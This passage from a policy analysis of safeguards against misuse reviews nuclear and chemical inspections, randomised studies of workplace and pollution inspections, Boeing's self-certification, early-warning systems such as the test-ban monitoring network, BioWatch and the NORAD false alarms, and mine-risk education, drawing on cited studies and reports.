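Comparing the chemical treaty with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, cannot isolate the effect of inspection because the two treaties differ in too many other ways. Members of the chemical treaty destroyed their declared weapons under supervision, while the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret germ programme after joining the biological one. But the Soviet programme grew during the Cold War, and the chemical treaty took effect after it had ended, when Washington and Moscow already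 wanted to get rid of ageing stocks. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect, which may be partly why negotiators agreed to inspections for them. Inspectors can count thousands of tonnes of munitions, but a state can regrow a germ from a single vial. Biological attacks have also been rarer than chemical ones despite the lack of inspectors, probably because chemical weapons are more useful in war.

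### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, four years after the last teams left. American and British leaders said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. A new UN inspectorate under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix made more than 700 inspections in less than four months and found no stocks of forbidden chemical or biological weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He added that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fakes.

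Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Their own search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

ElBaradei's findings were more definite than Blix's. Blix had not declared Iraq free of weapons, because Iraq could not account for everything it had once made, and he asked for more months to finish the work. Someone who was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought inspectors had a 70% chance of finding them if they existed, should have become about 73% sure after the inspectors found none. A second, independent search that also found none would have lowered this to about 45%. Officials who remembered how much inspectors had missed before 1991 had grounds to doubt a brief search, but the same reasoning supported Blix's request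 for more time. Accurate inspections can prevent a mistaken war only if the governments considering it are willing to change their minds.

### Do inspectors catch cheats or deter them?

Critics of the IAEA argue that it is rarely the first to discover a secret nuclear programme, and the record supports them. Iraq's programme came to light as a result of the Gulf War, intelligence agencies exposed those of Libya and Syria, and an opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz. North Korea is the only case in which the inspectors' own measurements provided the first strong proof of cheating.

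This tally leaves out any governments that inspection deterred. None of the five countries in it had an Additional Protocol in force when its programme came to light, so the tally mainly tests the older inspection system. It cannot show that the newer system works, because governments with something to hide have reason not to accept an Additional Protocol.

Defenders reply that inspection deters some states and pushes the rest into slower and more expensive methods. Iraq's behaviour fits this account. For years it left its inspected reactor fuel alone and spent heavily on secret enrichment, partly with a magnetic method that the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War, and it turned to the inspected fuel only when it expected a war. Another possible explanation is that the fuel held enough uranium for only about one bomb and Iraq wanted an arsenal. Still, all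 five countries did their illegal work mainly outside the material and buildings that inspectors checked. This displacement is useful if the alternative takes longer and requires purchases that intelligence agencies can notice.

No one knows how many states inspection has deterred, and the statistical studies of the NPT cannot separate the effect of inspectors from that of the treaty's other parts. Iran's enriched uranium is harder for defenders of inspection to explain. Iran built up most of it in declared plants that inspectors visited regularly, because the NPT allows enrichment for peaceful purposes. Iran went on enriching for years while the inspectors accurately measured the growing stock and reported it to the Board.

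## Inspectors and auditors of companies and laboratories

When the IAEA finds a violation, it has to persuade other governments to act, but a factory inspector can ask a court in the same country to fine the owner or close the site, and the police will enforce the order. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with high-polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the year before the experiment, the state regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. The main difficulty for national inspectorates is that they have many sites to cover and few staff.

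Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours in textile mills, and the government appointed four inspectors to enforce it in roughly 3,000 mills. Earlier laws had achieved little because they left enforcement to local magistrates, some of whom owned mills. The new inspectors could enter a mill, question workers and fine the owner. But England did not register births until 1837, so the inspectors often could not establish a child's age and relied on certificates from local doctors.

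In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson, Levine and Toffel write in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of them. If that is the yearly rate, the average workplace is inspected less than once a century.

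### What a workplace inspection achieves

Simple comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces are misleading, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident. This makes inspected sites look dangerous. It can also make inspections look effective, since injury rates usually fall after a spike whether or not anyone visits.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's state safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which made the effect of inspections easier to measure. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, his testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) describes a study with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson that compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison group, and there was evidence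 that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers used insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. They found no sign that inspections cost jobs or put firms out of business, but their estimate for sales was consistent with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%.

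Reviewers for the US Department of Labor disagreed with Levine's comparison of the study to a clinical trial. CLEAR's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the evidence as "moderate" because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn firms to inspect. They therefore chose comparison firms by matching, and some of these may have been firms that the agency had selected but its inspectors had skipped.

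The same team then studied 13,251 hazardous workplaces that OSHA had entered in lotteries for inspection between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that inspections reduced injuries involving time off work by about 4% over four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 injuries on average, or about $4,250 per injury prevented if the effect is real.

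Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The 4% estimate is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the sites that had not been chosen, which shrank the difference between the groups. But the 4% figure comes from the analysis that the team had committed to in advance, so it is less likely to reflect a favourable choice of method. A reduction of between 4% and 9% seems a reasonable estimate.

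Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, found a reduction in injuries of about 20% at sites whose injury rates were just high enough to put them on OSHA's priority list. The estimate applies only to sites near that cutoff, and the effect is small and statistically insignificant in the data collected in 2007. They note that most earlier studies found little or no effect.

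There is less evidence on mining. CLEAR's *What do we know about the effectiveness of mine health and safety* (2021) found 15 studies of mine safety measures, only two of which concerned enforcement. One linked higher penalties per violation to fewer injuries, but did not look at deaths. The other found fewer injuries and citations when companies disclosed mine safety records in their financial reports. CLEAR rated both studies moderate, but neither shows whether an extra inspection makes a mine safer. On workplace safety more generally, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) examined 53 reviews and found that the underlying studies were often of poor quality.

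Studies of inspected sites may also miss the effect on other companies. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that a fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and that the effect was almost as strong on other plants as on the one fined. An additional fine reduced violations much more than an additional inspection did, and non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. Inspections may still help on their own, since Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. Neither study was a randomised trial, so both results are less certain.

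### Auditors whom the company pays

Governments often rely on private auditors to check companies. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting a violation. Gujarat has required audits of this kind since 1996, with three visits a year to measure air and water pollution. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, to a different audit system for two years.

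| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, who remeasured a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

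A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors on the usual fee could not afford to take all the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while independent engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers'.

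The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement was not due only to better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, but they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

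Because the reform changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Remeasurement was probably essential, since without it auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being checked, there was an 89% chance that an engineer would remeasure at least one of ten invented readings.

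Duflo and colleagues believed that auditors had the same conflict of interest in every market for third-party audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. They cited research on credit ratings, which found that when an agency paid by the companies it rated had more business at stake, its ratings differed more from those of an agency paid by investors.

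### Discretion and capture

The same researchers tested whether more inspections by the regulator itself would reduce pollution. Their experiment, described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, covered 960 plants. In a randomly chosen group of 481, each plant received at least one inspection a year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the remaining three quarters. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but the regulator could not choose which plants in the group received the extra visits.

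*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that extra inspections of randomly chosen plants raised compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these visits were badly targeted, because they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. Left to its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, from Microeconomic Insights, reports that the regulator often already knew about the worst polluters, so random visits found few new plants to punish. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They based this estimate on a model fitted to the data, because no group in the experiment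 received extra visits of the regulator's choosing.

Discretion helps only if officials want to find violations. Economists call a regulator "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery if officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or answer to a ministry that promotes the industry.

Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission found that the agency and the plant's owner had both known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power to the plant, but the agency had not forced the company to act. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. Japan replaced the agency with a more independent regulator in 2012.

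Random selection makes it harder for officials to spare their friends, but it wastes visits on sites with few problems. Gujarat's regulator does not seem to have protected the worst polluters, since it concentrated on the plants it thought were dirtiest. A published formula for choosing sites could limit favouritism without wasting as many visits. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using statistical predictions to choose workplaces. The estimate comes from a simulation, and employers might learn to manipulate the records used to make the predictions.

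### Boeing and self-certification

Some regulators need fewer staff because they let companies certify part of their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees understand the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

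During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful without telling the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. A congressional investigation found that some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

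Self-certification was one of several causes. Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus, and the investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, which looks like regulatory capture. The case shows how delegation can fail but not how often it does, and manufacturers have certified many safe aircraft this way. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over which employees may act for it and introduced penalties for companies that put pressure on them.

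### Do these results apply to deliberate misuse?

None of these experiments involved people who wanted to hurt anyone. Employers usually want fewer injuries, if only because injuries are expensive, so they may welcome an inspector's advice about a dangerous machine. Someone secretly making a weapon would use an inspector's visit to learn what inspectors look for.

The Gujarat audits are a closer comparison because auditors there deceived the regulator. But the engineers who exposed them knew which sites to visit and what to measure. Volkswagen's deception was harder to detect. Its diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. Regulators' standard tests missed this for years, in about 11 million cars. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by measuring emissions on the road.

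The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested whether American regulators can detect a dishonest applicant. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and applied for a licence to buy equipment containing radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the licence within 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators then removed the quantity limit from the licence and found suppliers willing to sell to them. They had also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew that application when the regulator said it would inspect their premises first.

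In 2016 the GAO tried again with three fake companies. Regulators turned two down after closer scrutiny but licensed the third, because an official accepted its promises about future security. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are more relevant to deliberate misuse than a fall in workplace injuries, because the applicants were trying to deceive the regulator.

### Negligent companies and malicious insiders

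A negligent company that saves money by leaving a storeroom unlocked or not checking its customers is much like the firms in the California and Gujarat studies, so inspections and fines could plausibly improve its behaviour too. An inspector can see a broken lock or an empty logbook without working out anyone's motives.

Even a company that follows every rule can have a malicious insider. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear facility in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took a little at a time because he knew the facility's accounts allowed for losses of about 3%. Police caught him by chance when they arrested his acquaintances for a different theft. A laboratory would be even less likely to notice the theft of a single vial of germs.

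An inspector who visits for a day is unlikely to catch an employee who steals materials. But the inspector can check whether the employer requires two people to be present when anyone opens a store, searches staff as they leave and investigates small losses that keep recurring. These controls depend on honest managers, but in the companies that Aum Shinrikyo used to buy chemicals, the managers were part of the plot. An inspector there would have needed information from suppliers, neighbours or former members.

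## Early-warning systems

An early-warning system makes someone responsible for connecting signs of misuse and acting on them in time. In July 1994, eight months before Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, villagers near the group's compound complained of foul-smelling fumes. Police later found sarin residue nearby, and Aum had been buying chemicals, but nobody had the job of connecting these signs and acting on them.

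### Four steps from a sign to a response

An early-warning system can fail at any of four steps: collecting signs, judging them, alerting someone, or getting that person to act. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the system works about 66% of the time. Perfect sensors would raise this to 73% at most, because the other three steps can still fail.

Engineers describe an early-warning system partly by its sensitivity, which is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of danger-free periods in which the alarm goes off. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the point when it is too late to act. Waiting for a second reading can reduce false alarms, but it uses up lead time.

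### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an attack occurs on one sensor-day in 10,000 (a sensor-day is one sensor running for one day). The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. In a million sensor-days there are 100 attacks, and the sensor detects 99 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 days:

**share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%**

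Attacks are so rare that even an accurate sensor produces far more false alarms than real ones. Checking each alarm with a second, equally accurate test greatly reduces the false alarms if its errors are independent of the sensor's.

| Tests that must agree | Attacks detected out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two, independent | 98 | 100 | 49% |
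| Three, independent | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, but half the false alarms have a cause that fools both | 98 | about 5,050 | 2% |

Running the same kind of test twice may therefore achieve very little. The example also overstates how often attacks happen, since a network of 600 sensors would face one about every 17 days. If attacks were a thousand times rarer, or about one every 46 years for such a network, only one in a thousand alarms confirmed by two independent tests would be real.

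### The network that listens for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs the treaty's monitoring network. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321. Some stations measure tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

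Tremors reach the seismic stations within minutes and can reveal an explosion, but they cannot prove that it was nuclear. Radioactive xenon gas can prove that, though it may take weeks to leak out and drift to a station. The two checks are nearly independent, because large chemical explosions release no xenon, and the factories that release it when making medical isotopes do not shake the ground.

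The CTBTO's monitoring network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. According to the organisation's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, the network was only 60% operational at the time of the first test, in October 2006, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected radioactive xenon. No station found radioactive gas after the second test, in 2009. In 2013 the CTBTO sent its members data on the third test before North Korea announced it.

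This is a strong record of detection, but North Korea was not trying to hide its tests. It announced the 2006 test six days in advance, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the explosion, before the xenon was detected in Canada. North Korea conducted five more tests despite the sanctions.

In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test near its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China denied, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had detected two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network can identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The tremors were far below that level, so the data could not establish their cause. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections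 and other ways to investigate, but nobody can use them until it enters into force.

Monitoring data can also help clear a suspected country. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, had rejected social media claims that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

### Missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

A false alarm about a missile attack is more dangerous than one about a nuclear test, because it could start a war rather than a diplomatic argument. There is also much less time to respond. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, records that American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. For missiles launched from submarines near the coast, one radar system gave only three to seven minutes.

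On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow fed into the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, Brzezinski was told the number was 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, which was not carrying him, took off during the alert.

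The cause in June 1980 was a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero, to check that the circuits worked. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified accounts, which disagree on some details:

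- At 2:25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.
- At 2:27 the duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines.
- At 2:28 NORAD gave the all-clear, because no sensor had detected anything.
- At 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level emergency conference, although all the command posts already believed that the data were wrong.
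- At 2:51 an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.
- At 2:58 Strategic Air Command ended its alert.

The same error appeared three days later while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite signalled five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking the warnings, reported it as a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over an American missile base had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same area from a different angle, so that a reflection could not trigger false warnings from both at once.

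Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. Several levels of command above him would also have assessed the alarm. Soviet plans at the time were to launch missiles only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

After the 1980 alarms, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. Scott Sagan has argued that this was too optimistic, because officers might have reacted differently if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The peaceful outcomes do little to settle the disagreement. If each of these four alarms had carried a 20% chance of a nuclear launch, there would still have been a 41% chance of all four ending peacefully. The details support the narrower conclusion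 that officers could dismiss the alarms in 1979 and 1980 because they had separate sensors to check, though in 1980 they were still slow to stand down.

### BioWatch

The American government set up BioWatch in 2003 to detect airborne biological attacks. About 600 devices in more than 30 cities draw air through filters. Workers take the filters every day to laboratories that test them for the DNA of a few dangerous germs. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) reports that a result takes 12 to 36 hours and that the system cost nearly $87 million a year. BioWatch raised 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014, and none came from an attack.

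Most of the alarms came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a serious infection. Laboratories ran a second set of DNA tests on every positive result, but the relatives' DNA was similar enough to pass both sets, as in the last row of the table above. Department of Homeland Security officials had denied that these were "false positives", arguing that the system had detected something real, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Detecting a harmless relative does little to help a city decide whether to hand out antibiotics.

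BioWatch's false-alarm rate was very low. If 600 devices had run every day for those 12 years, 149 false alarms would amount to about one for every 17,600 filters, a rate more than 150 times lower than in the sensor example. But even if there had been one real attack every ten years, only about one alarm in 125 would have been real.

In 2011 and 2012 the laboratories adopted a stricter standard for a positive result and new tests that could tell the tularemia bacterium from its relatives. BioWatch raised no more alarms from the last of these changes through 2014. A stricter standard can also make a laboratory more likely to miss a real attack, and GAO found that the department lacked reliable information about the system's ability to detect one. Officials cannot release live anthrax over a city, so they have relied on test chambers, harmless substitutes and computer models to evaluate the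 system.

Attempts to replace BioWatch have gone badly. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled an automated version in 2014, after the Los Angeles Times (2012) had reported an estimated cost of $3.1 billion for its first five years. Technology intended for a later replacement detected simulated viruses in only 8 of 168 attempts, according to HSToday. WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that a 2021 government audit found BioWatch covered just 6 of 14 known threat agents. BioWatch still operates more than 600 devices, while newer projects look for germs by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and in samples from air travellers.

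This record makes the spending hard to justify. An undetected attack could kill thousands of people, so even a small chance of early detection might be worth $87 million a year, but the department has never established how large that chance is.

### New drugs in Europe

Since 1997, the European Union's early-warning system for new drugs has relied on police and customs laboratories, hospitals and poison centres, which come across new substances in their ordinary work. When one of them identifies a drug that nobody in Europe has reported before, the national government notifies the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) in Lisbon. The agency then tells the other countries, so their laboratories know what to look for.

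The EUDA received first reports of 50 new drugs in 2025 and now monitors 1,050 (EUDA, 2026). More than 100 of these are synthetic opioids, some so potent that a gram contains several thousand lethal doses, according to Euronews (2026).

Banning a drug takes much longer than reporting it. European laboratories first reported mephedrone, a stimulant, in 2008, but the EU did not order its members to ban it until December 2010. Some countries banned it sooner, including Britain in April 2010. Rules that took effect in 2018 shortened the process. The EU's drugs agency now has five weeks for an initial report and six weeks for a full risk assessment, and countries have six months to apply a ban instead of a year. Because the European Commission also has to draft the ban and submit it for scrutiny, the process probably still takes about a year. At the present rate, about 50 more drugs appear in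 that time, and producers can often get round a ban by slightly altering the molecule.

Most of the system's value therefore probably comes from warning doctors, laboratories and drug users about a dangerous drug while it is still legal. EUDA reports that it added a separate alert system for serious risks in 2025. The agency's figures show that laboratories are finding and reporting new drugs, but don't measure how many poisonings the warnings prevent. The number of reports also depends on how hard laboratories look for new drugs.

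### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United reported the incident, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association.

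The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before they share anything. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

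Protecting people from punishment when they report their own mistakes matters because the person who made a mistake is often the only one who knows about it. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and thinks nobody noticed. Without that protection, the pilot loses nothing by keeping quiet and risks a suspension by reporting the mistake. A protected report takes a few minutes and spares the pilot punishment if a controller did notice.

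NASA has collected more than 1.4 million aviation safety reports without ever revealing who sent one, and has issued more than 6,000 safety alerts. AOPA, a pilots' association, traces the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight, to these reports. At one time, about ten part-time experts read every report within three days, but the programme could fully process only 20% of them, according to InvestigateWest, a news organisation.

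It is hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and cockpit alarms have also improved. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it can rise either when flying becomes riskier or when pilots trust the system more.

A similar shield would be less useful against misuse. Attackers will not report themselves, and they should not be promised immunity for deliberate harm. But it could encourage people who helped an attacker by mistake to come forward, such as a supplier who realises after a delivery that the customer's story was false.

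### Why people ignore warnings

In November 2013, criminals who had broken into the network of Target, an American retail chain, installed software to collect and send out customers' card numbers. On 30 November, Target's new detection system raised an alarm. Security staff in Bangalore noticed it and told their colleagues in Minneapolis, who decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. The system raised more alarms on 2 December. It could have deleted the criminals' software automatically, but Target's staff had switched off that function. The company removed the software on 15 December, three days after American law enforcement officials had contacted it about suspicious card payments. By then the criminals had stolen about 40 million card numbers.

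One likely reason was alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop taking alarms seriously after many false ones. Target's security team had to assess a huge number of alerts, most of them harmless. If only 1% of alarms are real, an employee who ignores them all is right 99% of the time.

Authority was also divided, because the staff who first noticed the alarm had to refer it to an office on another continent. BioWatch has a similar difficulty, because a committee of local officials must decide whether an alarm indicates a threat to public health and how to respond. The cancelled automated version would have cut detection time from as much as 36 hours to less than six. But GAO was uncertain how many lives this could save, partly because the department had little control over the speed of the response.

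Finally, acting on a warning has a cost, which may be wasted. For Target, a full investigation could have disrupted sales in the busiest shopping weeks of the year. Acting makes sense when:

**chance the alarm is real × harm avoided by acting > cost of acting**

If closing a subway line costs $2 million and an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, closing the line is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $200 million of harm should the alarm be real. If a second test raises the chance to 50%, that threshold falls to $4 million. Officials who ignore an unconfirmed alarm may therefore be making a sensible decision, even if the alarm turns out to be real.

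Organisations can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a first step that causes little disruption and can be reversed, such as disconnecting one server or closing one station while they run another test. Strategic Air Command's order to start the bombers' engines was one such step. Even reversible steps carry some risk, because an opponent may see them and respond. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, an official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

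### Does warning prevent misuse?

Most early-warning systems detect an act only after it has begun. The test-ban network detects explosions, missile-warning satellites detect launches, and BioWatch detects germs already in the air. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) gives BioWatch's goal as reducing illness and death after an attack. A warning may also trigger another safeguard, such as a drug ban or an inspection.

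Warning systems might prevent misuse by deterring it. The CTBTO credits the test-ban treaty with helping to create a strong norm against nuclear testing. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than a dozen of them since the treaty opened for signature in 1996. The monitoring network cannot explain most of this fall, because the Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the network existed. The network may help to keep testing rare now, since a government could not expect to hide a large explosion.

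Missile warning may deter in a different way, by letting bombers take off before enemy missiles arrive, so that a surprise attack gains the attacker less. This is plausible, but nobody can test it, and any benefit has to be weighed against the risk that a false alarm starts a war.

Warning prevents misuse most directly when it reveals preparations, as when a German shop's report of a chemical purchase helped the police stop the planned attack on the Frankfurt cycle race. Such signs are hard to judge, because most people who buy the same chemicals have honest reasons. The people being watched can also learn what gave them away. In December 1995, American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in India, and the American ambassador raised the matter with Indian officials. India did not test then, although historians disagree about how much American pressure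 mattered. It hid its next preparations better, partly by working at night, and in May 1998 the CIA learned of the first explosions from India's public announcement.

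## Public and professional education about risks

The shop that helped German police stop an attack on the Frankfurt cycle race reported the purchase only because someone there found it suspicious. Risk education tries to make such reactions more common. It has four main audiences, and success means something different for each.

| Audience | What teachers want them to do | What would count as success | Easier measure that can mislead |
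|---|---|---|---|
| Possible victims | Protect themselves | Fewer injuries and losses | Number of people taught, test scores |
| Practitioners, such as scientists | Refuse harmful work and report suspicions | More refusals and well-founded reports | Knowledge of the rules |
| Voters | Press for rules | Rules that would not otherwise exist | Worry in opinion polls |
| Possible wrongdoers | Decide against it | Fewer attempts | Stated intentions |

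Refusals to take part in misuse and abandoned plots are hard to count, so most evaluators measure test scores and opinions instead. The evidence is strongest for education aimed at possible victims, because accidents and scams happen often enough to study.

### Landmines

Landmines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Clearing mines is slow and expensive, so aid organisations teach people to recognise, avoid and report explosives. Landmine Monitor's *Mine/ERW Risk Education* (2008) counted more than 8.4 million people who received such lessons directly in 2007, but no organisation had yet broadly assessed whether the lessons worked.

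Some mine-safety lectures in Afghanistan may have done harm. *Epidemiological geomatics in evaluation of mine risk education in Afghanistan* (Andersson and Mitchell, 2006) describes a survey from 1997 and 1998 of 86 clusters of 100 to 120 households. Some people had attended lectures by aid organisations, and others had followed a BBC radio soap opera about mine safety. Those who had attended the lectures were more likely to report a mine. But they were also more likely to search for scrap metal or to admire people who walked into minefields, and their risk of injury was significantly higher after the lectures began. They tended to injure their hands, arms, eyes and torso, as people do when they try to defuse a mine rather than step on one. Many of the lecturers were professional deminers, who may have explained how a detonator works and so given their listeners false confidence.

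The soap opera seemed to improve behaviour and reduce injuries. But neither result comes from a randomised trial. People who already handled mines may have been more likely to attend a lecture, and cautious people more likely to listen to the programme.

Knowing about a danger does not always make adults avoid it. *Risk factors for unsafe behaviors toward grenades among rural populations* (Boyd, Becknell and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 928 adults and 562 children in parts of Colombia with many leftover explosives. Nearly half the adults had come across a grenade, and 26% of those had done something unsafe, such as moving it or failing to tell anyone. The adults who had behaved unsafely scored almost as well on an eight-question test about explosives as those who had behaved safely (5.6 against 5.8). Among children who had come across a grenade, however, each extra correct answer was associated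 with about 30% lower odds of unsafe behaviour.

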